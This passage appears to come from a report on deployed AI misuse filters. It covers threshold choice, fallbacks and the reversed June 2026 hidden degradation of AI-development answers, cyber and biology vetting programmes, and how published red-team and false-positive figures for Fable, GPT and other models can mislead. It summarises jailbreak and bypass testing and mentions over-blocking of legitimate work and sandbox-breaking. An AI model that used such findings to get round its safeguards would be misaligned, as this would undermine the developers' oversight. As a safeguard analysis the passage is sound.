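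A developer could use this method to choose a threshold. A stricter filter should make each answer take longer to obtain, so the developer could test several settings and use the least strict one that keeps the estimated risk below the limit. The developer would not have to decide how much weight to give each false positive, but it would have to justify the limit.

The method also accounts for the time attackers lose when their accounts are suspended. In the main test, Clymer and colleagues would let red-team members continue after an offence that would normally get them banned, but add a time penalty. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer can then compare a stricter filter with better account checks, which may delay attackers just as much without blocking more harmless requests.

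Testing continues after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a correction within a month would come soon enough. A developer that can correct weaknesses quickly can therefore justify a less strict filter, provided that attackers need a long time to turn the model's answers into harm.

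Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It relies on experts to guess the number of attempts and the damage, and if they make every guess cautiously, the result may exaggerate the danger and burden the developer unnecessarily. But a developer can measure the time needed to get past the safeguards, which is more informative than a catch rate on old attacks.

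The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, who would need at least two weeks before they had any chance of causing large-scale harm. It does not cover the well-resourced groups that led Anthropic to block most of biology. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when an attacker could act within days. A developer worried about those attackers can't count on having a month to repair the filter, and so has more reason to keep a wide margin from the start.

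## Deciding what a blocked user gets

When a filter flags a request, the developer can refuse it, hand it to a weaker model and tell the user, weaken the answer without telling the user, or let it through if the sender is vetted. The choice affects how much harm a false positive does, and therefore how readily the filter can flag requests.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a hospital IT engineer asks a model whether attackers could use a newly published flaw against the hospital's booking system, and the filter flags the question.

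If the developer refuses the request, the engineer gets no answer and has to reword the question, do the work by hand or try another company's model. An attacker who sends the same question learns that this wording triggers the filter, and can try another. Because each false positive leaves a legitimate user with no answer, the developer can tolerate relatively few of them.

With a visible fallback, the engineer gets a weaker model's answer and knows to treat it with more care. The attacker also gets a weaker answer, and learns from the notice that the filter fired, just as they would from a refusal. The weaker answer adds little danger if the model that wrote it is already on public sale. Because each false positive does less harm, the developer can make the filter more cautious.

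If the developer secretly weakens the answer, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the booking system is safe, because the answer looks normal. The attacker learns much less about the filter, because only the quality of the answer shows that it was triggered. The developer can therefore filter a narrower set of requests, with less need for a wide margin against people who test its limits. A narrower filter makes fewer mistakes, but each one does more harm because the user doesn't know about it.

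If the developer has vetted the engineer, the request goes through, and the engineer has lost only the time spent applying. An attacker benefits only by passing the vetting or taking over a vetted account, either of which would give them the strong model with that filter relaxed. Vetting also lets the developer keep the public filter strict, as long as the people who need the blocked work can get approved.

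### What happens when Fable's filter fires

Anthropic combines refusals, visible fallbacks and vetting, and the default depends on the product. In its web, desktop and mobile apps, Anthropic automatically sends a flagged Fable request to the most recent Opus model and tells the user which model answered. By August, the fallback model was Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

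When the system blocks a request to Fable made through the programming interface (API), the developer gets a refusal by default, with a reason that includes a category a program can read. The developer can write code that retries the request with another model, or opt in to have Anthropic's servers do it, in which case the response records the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch to another model is automatic and the customer cannot turn it off, but the system logs it each time.

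A refusal is a sensible default for software because a program may not detect a change of model. A research group might have Fable classify 10,000 scientific abstracts overnight. If Opus handles 600 of them and nobody checks the log, the group may mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the papers. With refusals, the group would instead have 600 missing results, which are inconvenient but easy to notice. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises researchers who use Fable 5.1 to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

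A fallback does not guarantee an answer, because Opus has its own filters. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, explains that those models also block prohibited and high-risk dual-use security work by default. A penetration tester who asks for an exploit may therefore be blocked on Fable and again on Opus. The fallback mainly helps people whose requests Fable blocks only as part of its safety margin. Õunapuu, the engineer who turned to an open-weight model, wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploit code to attack Õunapuu's own services. Õunapuu complains on ./techtipsy that Claude sends such questions to an older model, which still tries to block the work.

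When the filter fires, the fallback seems to remove most of the newer model's extra danger, leaving an attacker with roughly what Opus 4.8 already offered. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filter kept routing the tasks to Opus.

A visible fallback also lets users report mistakes. They can use a feedback command in Claude Code, click the thumbs-down button in the apps, or file an appeal about an API request. Anthropic uses these reports to adjust its classifiers.

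### OpenAI's rerouting of coding requests

OpenAI was using a fallback in February 2026, four months before Fable 5. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but warned that developers and security professionals might notice the rerouting while it adjusted the classifiers.

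In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a blog post about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Vaughan (2026) cites dozens of GitHub reports of legitimate work that the system rerouted to another model by mistake. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports without knowing how many requests the system handled. The reports probably also leave out many mistakes, because programmers can only report the reroutes they notice. Codex shows a notice when it reroutes a request, but API users have to check the model's name in the response log.

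After repeated flags, OpenAI can also send all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the restriction ends or the user clears the flags through its vetting programme. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying, but it makes repeated false positives much worse. A programmer whose login code triggers the filter several times could lose access to the stronger model even for designing a web page, and might have to verify their identity to get it back. By contrast, Anthropic describes Fable's fallback as applying to the individual request that the filter flags.

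Users' complaints have some effect. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, August 2026) says an OpenAI engineer confirmed that the company uses reports of false positives to train the classifier.

### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Anthropic briefly tried secret weakening when it released Fable 5 on June 9. It wanted to stop other companies from using the model to build advanced AI systems, because it was concerned that rivals might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips, setting up the computer systems that train very large models, and preparing the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that rule does little to stop those most willing to break it. Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly worried about foreign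 adversaries, who would open new accounts after a ban. It also had an obvious commercial interest in the restriction, as thezvi pointed out while defending the company's right to impose it.

The original system card said that, unlike with cybersecurity and biology, users would get no notice. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or applying a small set of modified weights. The system card specifically ruled out sending requests to a lesser model, although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the policy as quietly doing so.

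Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

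This reasoning is sound but incomplete. thezvi argues that a visible fallback lets attackers learn exactly which requests trigger the classifier, so the developer has to block a much wider range of requests to compensate. Some users were already joking, or perhaps boasting, about the words they avoided so that Fable would help with their AI research. Someone with worse intentions could get around the classifier the same way.

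But people reacted furiously. The announcement was deep inside a system card of more than 300 pages, and it left anyone doing machine learning research wondering whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or deliberate interference. Many people insisted online that the true rate was far above 0.03%. They couldn't check the figure, and Anthropic had no good way to reassure them.

thezvi argued that the worry did more damage than the safeguard. In a million requests, Anthropic expected to weaken 300. If users worried about 3% of their requests, that would be 30,000. A visible filter that fired ten times as often as the hidden one would interrupt 3,000 requests, and even those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8. By this count the cruder visible filter is better, although the 3% is thezvi's illustration and not a measurement.

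Hidden safeguards also deprive the developer of complaints. A student can report the mistake when a question about protein goes to Opus, but may never know that an answer about training a language model was secretly weakened, and might publish a wrong conclusion based on it. Anthropic's expectation of very few false positives therefore depended on its own testing, because affected users would not have known there was a mistake to report.

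Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. On June 11 Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the changes in a changelog. It replaced the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about how the earlier version affected the model's alignment. It also deleted a word that had implied the AI-development safeguard was different in nature from the others.

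Anthropic warned that users would face more false positives while it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. It promised to keep this period as short as possible and said it was also adjusting the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to fire less often on harmless requests.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this kind of request. thezvi thought some critics were overreacting, since every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways that users cannot see. That is true, but a researcher still needs to know whether an answer is the model's best attempt. For most filters, a developer should prefer to tell users when the filter has acted and accept the extra false positives.

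### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals who are told about a block still need to get their work done. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cybersecurity filters for people it has vetted.

In July 2026 the programme was free, had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models. Approval let a vetted tester do more with Opus but did not extend to Fable. When Anthropic launched Fable, it promised to expand access to Mythos 5 "soon" through a broader programme. It opened its strongest models to applicants on October 6, 119 days after the launch, as announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026). Applicants can now choose between three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and later Mythos models.

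| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
| What it unlocks | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
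| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The terms come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page the company has revised several times. Applicants first verify their identity in an online portal. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, and only an administrator can apply on their behalf. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

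The applicant then describes their security work and confirms that they have certain protections in place, because anyone who stole the account would also get its relaxed filters. For Defense Access, organisations must currently use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. Stricter rules begin on December 15, 2026. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections.

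Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that attacking systems is their job. A company's in-house team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year. It must also show its testers' skill and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. A testing firm can instead show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

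In larger organisations, an administrator has to assign approved access to particular roles or workspaces, so a newly approved tester may still be blocked until that is done. Anthropic also admits that its filters will sometimes stop work that a tier allows. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or requests with a stated malicious purpose, and none affects the biology filters.

Anthropic may turn down an honest applicant. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists considerations such as whether a government could force the applicant's organisation to hand over its access and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

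The programme also shows that what gets blocked in practice has moved away from the rules Anthropic published in July. Those rules classed analysing malware as benign on Fable 5, but the October page warned that the filters on public models might interrupt this work and suggested that affected professionals apply. Students may therefore have to show ID before they can use the model to analyse a virus.

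### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI set up its vetting programme at the same time as the rerouting and announced it on February 5 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity on a website, companies could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply for them.

In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for defensive work that refuses less often and can analyse software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview a week earlier. The article also described Mythos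 as the more powerful model, so OpenAI's wider release may have been just as cautious.

*GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by May, verified individuals and approved companies got GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for defensive work, while the most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available by invitation only. From June 1, individuals who wanted the most capable cyber models also had to turn on stronger account security.

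OpenAI now runs this access under the name Daybreak, with tiers called Blue and Red. Individuals must pass an identity check, and OpenAI tells them to confirm their plan, account security settings and hardware security keys (physical devices that prove who is signing in) before they ask for help with access. When reviewing a request, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours a maintainer of widely used software over someone who looks after one small website.

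Approved users of the Codex app turn on reduced refusals with a toggle. In the API, at least for GPT-6.1 Terra, a request gets the standard safeguards unless the program asks for the relaxed ones. This is a useful precaution because approved users don't need relaxed safeguards for ordinary tasks, and other programs on the same account won't get them by accident.

### Access for biologists

Vetted access took longer to arrive in biology. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, it said trusted access would serve the professional researchers the filter still blocked. On August 27 it reported enrolling the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. Everyone else in professional biology and chemistry was limited to Opus.

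In early September, this Life Sciences Verification Program was still open only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that scientists would soon be able to enrol and use the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. When the next version was released, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described it as available to vetted organisations through the company's life sciences and cybersecurity verification programmes. But for most of the summer, a vaccine researcher could not fill in a form and expect an answer in two days, as a security engineer could. The broad biology filter therefore restricted professionals more than a comparison of the two programmes in December would suggest.

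OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is also for selected institutions. They must have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work. The form for its biology programme lists approved uses, including vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. On the same form, OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have ways for staff to report misconduct and controls against insiders who might misuse the model. A university can usually provide these, but an independent biologist probably can't.

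### Small firms and individual engineers

The same problem affects small security firms, such as a company whose only employee tests shops' websites. To get Red Team Access, a firm needs an accreditation, membership of a recognised security body, a recent credit for finding a flaw, or at least two certified testers. A one-person firm therefore cannot qualify unless it meets one of the first three conditions.

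If the firm does qualify, the approval covers only its own systems. To use the model for customers, it must first join the programme and then submit another application, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Red Team Access has a two-week target, so the firm would wait about three weeks in total before using the model for a client, and longer while Anthropic has a backlog. A large bank with its own testers needs only the first approval to test its own systems.

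Individual engineers have an easier route through Defense Access, but many of them don't think they should need one. Õunapuu compares the ID check to applying for permission to buy a knife, and objects that Anthropic may refuse even someone protecting their own service. Anthropic's target time for a decision has also changed, from two business days in July to seven in October to the current two days for Defense Access. Even two days may be too long for someone who discovers a flaw on a Friday and needs to fix it that evening.

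Anthropic mainly responds by offering blocked users some of the capability inside a product. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, published shortly before Anthropic expanded the vetting programme, announced that Claude Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches. A customer's security team can use the tool without going through the vetting programme. The team gets much of Mythos 5's skill at finding flaws, but the product limits what the team can ask the model to do with those flaws.

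This partly answers the complaint. It would help an engineer like Õunapuu, who wanted to find and fix a simple flaw, if their employer had an Enterprise plan. It would not help someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and a two-person firm is unlikely to buy an Enterprise plan just for this. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, may be easier to get access to. Fras writes in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that people can start scanning code they own with it without joining an enterprise programme.

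Volunteers who maintain open-source software have gained more. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly checks open-source projects with the company's strongest models. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that fix flaws in open-source software or try new ways to secure it.

Scanners can help attackers too, because anyone can download open-source code and look for flaws in it. But if a tool only reports flaws and suggests patches, an attacker still has to write the exploit, while a defender can often apply the patch immediately. For a developer that can't vet every small firm quickly, a restricted tool is a good way to serve some of the people its filter blocks.

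## Judging the published tests of deployed filters

Most people who have to judge a filter can't test it themselves, so they rely on results that its developer publishes. The two most important results are the share of harmful requests the filter blocks, called recall, and the share of harmless requests it blocks. Neither is much use alone, because a developer can improve either one just by moving the filter's threshold. Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and 5.1 contain many results on harmful requests and attacks, but far fewer on how often the filters block harmless requests.

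### Harmful cyber tasks on Fable 5

One test in the Fable 5 card uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of the software and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%.

This is a strong result, but it is narrower than the number of attempts suggests. The 410 attempts include ten for each flaw, so they are far from independent, and they all concern one piece of software. Every attempt is also an attack, so a filter that flagged every programming session would have scored even higher.

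The filter took an average of 27 turns to fire, which may be too late if an attacker needs only a few short steps. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the filter kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber tests, but those tests included no attempts to evade the filter.

Anthropic tested evasion separately, using its 400-turn automated attacker. The attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their usual filters. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the filter rather than a lack of skill.

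The comparison is fairly convincing because the same attacker faced all three models. The 5% is harder to interpret. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex ones, so the rate for realistic attacks could be lower. But a skilled person might find approaches that the automated attacker never tries.

### A refusal rate of 0.01%

According to the same card, Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions for the model. The test used sensitive but acceptable requests from 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, in seven languages.

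Anthropic ran this test with the filters on, at a time when they were blocking almost all of biology. The refusal rate could still be as low as 0.01% because the test covers general policy topics, not the daily work of biologists or security engineers. Fallbacks may also have lowered the rate, since the user doesn't get a refusal when Opus 4.8 answers a request that the filter blocked. The 0.01% therefore doesn't show how often the filter interrupted biologists.

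The matching figures for Fable 5.1, 0% and 0.34%, come from tests that Anthropic ran without its production filters, so they measure only the model and its instructions. The same caution applies to bad results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled long conversations about biological weapons less well than Mythos 5 did, but this finding doesn't measure the filter that Fable 5.1 users would encounter.

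### Outside attacks on Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic announced that an external bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Details in the system card make this less reassuring. Anthropic ran two contests with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In the public contest, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind a filter similar to Fable's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single, fairly simple task. In the private contest, participants attacked Fable itself, and all 2,000 submissions failed.

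The 1,000 hours in the card were therefore spent attacking a different model. Anthropic also notes that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and that identity checks kept the private contest small. Real attackers may face none of these restrictions. The public attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so many of them were probably quick tries.

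Even 1,000 hours on Fable 5 would not have given a probability of failure. Suppose successful attacks occur at random at a steady rate. If testers find none in T hours, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below

−ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

For a 1,000-hour contest, the upper limit is 3 successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten attackers each working 40 hours a week would together succeed about once a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the contest can't show that. The calculation also assumes that the attackers are no more skilled than the contestants.

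The testers' skill makes a large difference to the result. Two outside groups tested the final launch version of the filter and got almost opposite results. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. The UK's AISI developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got answers to single questions on subjects such as exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

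These results are consistent because the partner used attacks that Anthropic could have prepared for, while AISI developed its own. A perfect score against public techniques suggests that the filter will stop people who copy a prompt from the internet, but it is weak evidence that the filter will stop experts.

AISI warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because its testing was rushed and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The times can still be compared with Anthropic's expectation that the filter would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI got past the filter on single questions after a few hours, but had not yet done so for complete attacks when it reported.

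Anthropic also hired testing companies, which mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version and then got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but it found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE could not get the model to complete any of its tasks but found the filter inconsistent on marginal dual-use cases. This inconsistency also matters to ordinary users, because the filter may allow one harmless job and block a similar one.

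The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic updated them in response to Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence that the safeguards work well, because the government had just restricted the model over a bypass and had no obvious reason to be generous. But Anthropic reported CAISI's view in a single sentence and didn't give the tasks, the hours spent or a failure rate, so readers can't compare it with AISI's findings.

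### The Fable 5.1 tests

The Fable 5.1 card reports tests of both kinds of error, at least for cybersecurity. The filter flagged 100% of the harmful requests, which came from Anthropic's prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories. Anthropic describes this test as saturated. It can no longer show that a later filter is better, though it may reveal that one is worse.

Anthropic then tested searches for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 may search source code, the form programmers write, because defenders usually have it. The filter still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers more often have only that. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 did, and about as few as Claude Opus 5 did at launch. Claude Sonnet 5, included for comparison, did not catch all the forbidden searches of compiled programs. The test covers both allowed and forbidden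 searches, so a developer can't improve its results simply by making the filter stricter.

For this test, Anthropic used real traffic that its monitoring probes had selected, and had a language model label it. Real traffic is more realistic than invented prompts, but the sample would leave out any attack that the probes couldn't distinguish from ordinary work. Fable's filter also starts with a probe, so it could miss the same attacks.

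The third test covers secure and defensive coding, such as patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 interrupts defenders less, but the test leaves out mixed sessions, in which someone might find a flaw, prove it is real and then fix it. A filter is likely to interrupt those sessions more often.

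Wrong labels can also distort the result. Suppose the grader labels 1,000 sessions as defensive, but 20 of them are really attacks. The filter correctly blocks those 20 and wrongly blocks 10 of the other 980. The test would show a false positive rate of 3%, when the true rate is about 1%. Other labeling errors can make a filter look better than it is. If the grader and the filter both miss a disguised attack, the test counts it as a harmless session that the filter was right to allow.

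Anthropic also reran its automated attacker, which succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, so the two filters are about equally robust by this measure. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and improved its checks since June, so it was right to retest Fable 5 instead of reusing the old 5% figure.

### When testers and developers count differently

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allowed everything the model had done. In four of the reported sessions, however, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

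Whether this counts as a failure depends on the definition. Anthropic considers Fable 5.1's contribution generic, defensive or educational, and expects weaker models to do about as well on their own. Anthropic could check this by giving the same testers only the weaker model. If they succeeded as often, Fable 5.1 would have given no uplift. Until someone runs that comparison, "no breaks" and "four exploits" are both fair summaries of the 74 hours.

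The other outside testers got less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. That is a good result for the harmful questions, but by the same reasoning as for the bug bounty, the true success rate on them could still be as high as about 3%.

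Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. On its severity scale, a jailbreak is critical if it is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks, and if the model gives a lot of uplift. A powerful jailbreak known only to a few experts might not meet this definition, so the statement does not rule one out.

### Percentage reductions without a starting rate

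Anthropic has mostly described its progress on harmless requests as percentage reductions. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 in its own testing. For Fable 5.1, it told Claude Code users to expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber filters (quoted by Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 in three products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

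These are probably real improvements, but users can't infer from them how often the filter will block their requests. If it blocked 90 of a biologist's 100 requests before a 40% reduction, and the reduction applied evenly, it would still block 54. Reductions are rarely even. The August update mainly helped with everyday health and education questions, so a drug researcher could have noticed little change even though fallbacks fell by 85% overall.

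News coverage can also misreport what a figure measures. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the 60% drop in interventions as a reduction in false positives. But an intervention can be a correct block, so fewer interventions could mean fewer mistakes, more missed attacks or both. Readers therefore need the recall figure for the same version of the filter.

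They also cannot safely combine the two 60% reductions, because the first covers interventions per session in Claude Code and the second covers blocks across Claude Code, the Claude app and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Two successive 60% cuts in the same measure would leave 16% of the original cyber blocks, a fall of 84% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

The Fable 5.2 figures give a rough idea of what the filter was blocking. If nearly all blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned either cybersecurity or biology, an overall fall of 55% means that about three-quarters of those blocks concerned cybersecurity. Far more people write code than study viruses, so this doesn't show that the biology filter is less strict.

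### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The best outside test of an OpenAI filter is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model with full production safeguards, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, and with no biology safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Every version with production safeguards refused all of them.

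An early version of the model rarely refused when tested without the classifiers, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the production version, it would have seen every request refused and missed the fault. Anyone who got past the classifiers would then have met little further resistance to this kind of request.

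SecureBio had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. It delivered preliminary findings after four days of testing, early enough for OpenAI to act on them. AISI, by contrast, had not finished testing Fable 5 when that model was released.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits. This result is hard to judge because the requests are dual-use. By blocking the other 97.6%, the safeguards prevent harm if attackers sent the requests but obstruct legitimate work if authorised testers did. Developers should therefore report dual-use requests separately from clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones.

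Developers can also report precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Because of the base-rate problem, a high precision figure is meaningful only if the developer also states what share of the test requests were harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% on a test with equal numbers of each, but under 1% if only 100 requests in a million are harmful.

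Google DeepMind's reported changes in safety scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash have the same weakness as Anthropic's percentage reductions. The miss rate in xAI's Grok 4.1 card measures a filter directly, but it doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless requests. It also leaves out refusals by the model itself, which accounted for nearly all the refusals LatchBio met on the later Grok 4.6.

### Averages that hide a blocked field

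Fable 5's launch average of under 5% of sessions was no guide for biologists, because the filter was blocking almost all of their field.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports an independent test in which the safeguards reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the scorers counted blocked questions as wrong, and the filter blocked easy and hard questions at the same rate, it blocked about 40% of the test. Exam questions are harmless, so nearly all of these blocks would be false positives. A benchmark is not a sample of scientists' real work, but this figure is a much better guide to how often the filter might block a chemist than an average over everyone's sessions.

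Fast Company reported an even lower rate, 0.05%, for Fable 5. The figure probably comes from the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues measured the same rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 existed. It is the share of all queries that a narrow weapons filter flagged, rightly or wrongly. That filter did not cover cybersecurity or ordinary biology, which account for most of the breadth of Fable 5's filters.

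The mistake is easy to miss because 0.05% of queries looks consistent with the 5% of sessions Anthropic announced for Fable 5. If blocks were spread at random over sessions of 100 queries, a rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 4.9% of sessions. The agreement is a coincidence, because the two numbers come from different models with different filters, and Fable 5's blocks were concentrated in a few subjects.

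### The published results side by side

The table gives the main results that have a usable figure or comparison. A dash marks a rate the test was not designed to measure.

| Developer | Model | Date | What was tested | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Unit | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Exploits for 41 browser flaws | 99.3% | – | Attempt of up to 300 turns | Anthropic |
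| Anthropic | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Cyberattack requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | 100% | – | Single request | Unnamed partner, for Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Simple attack tasks, automated attacker | 95% not completed | – | Task of up to 400 turns | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | June 2026 | Early use, all subjects | – | Under 5%, including correct blocks | Session | Anthropic |
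| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Prohibited and high-risk cyber examples | 100% | – | Example | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Defensive coding | – | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 | Session | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Revised attack tasks, automated attacker | 95.5% not completed | – | Task of up to 400 calls | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | 99% without a useful answer | – | Question | Gray Swan, for Anthropic |
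| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Early use in three products | – | 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including correct ones | Block | Anthropic, reported by Pogorelec |
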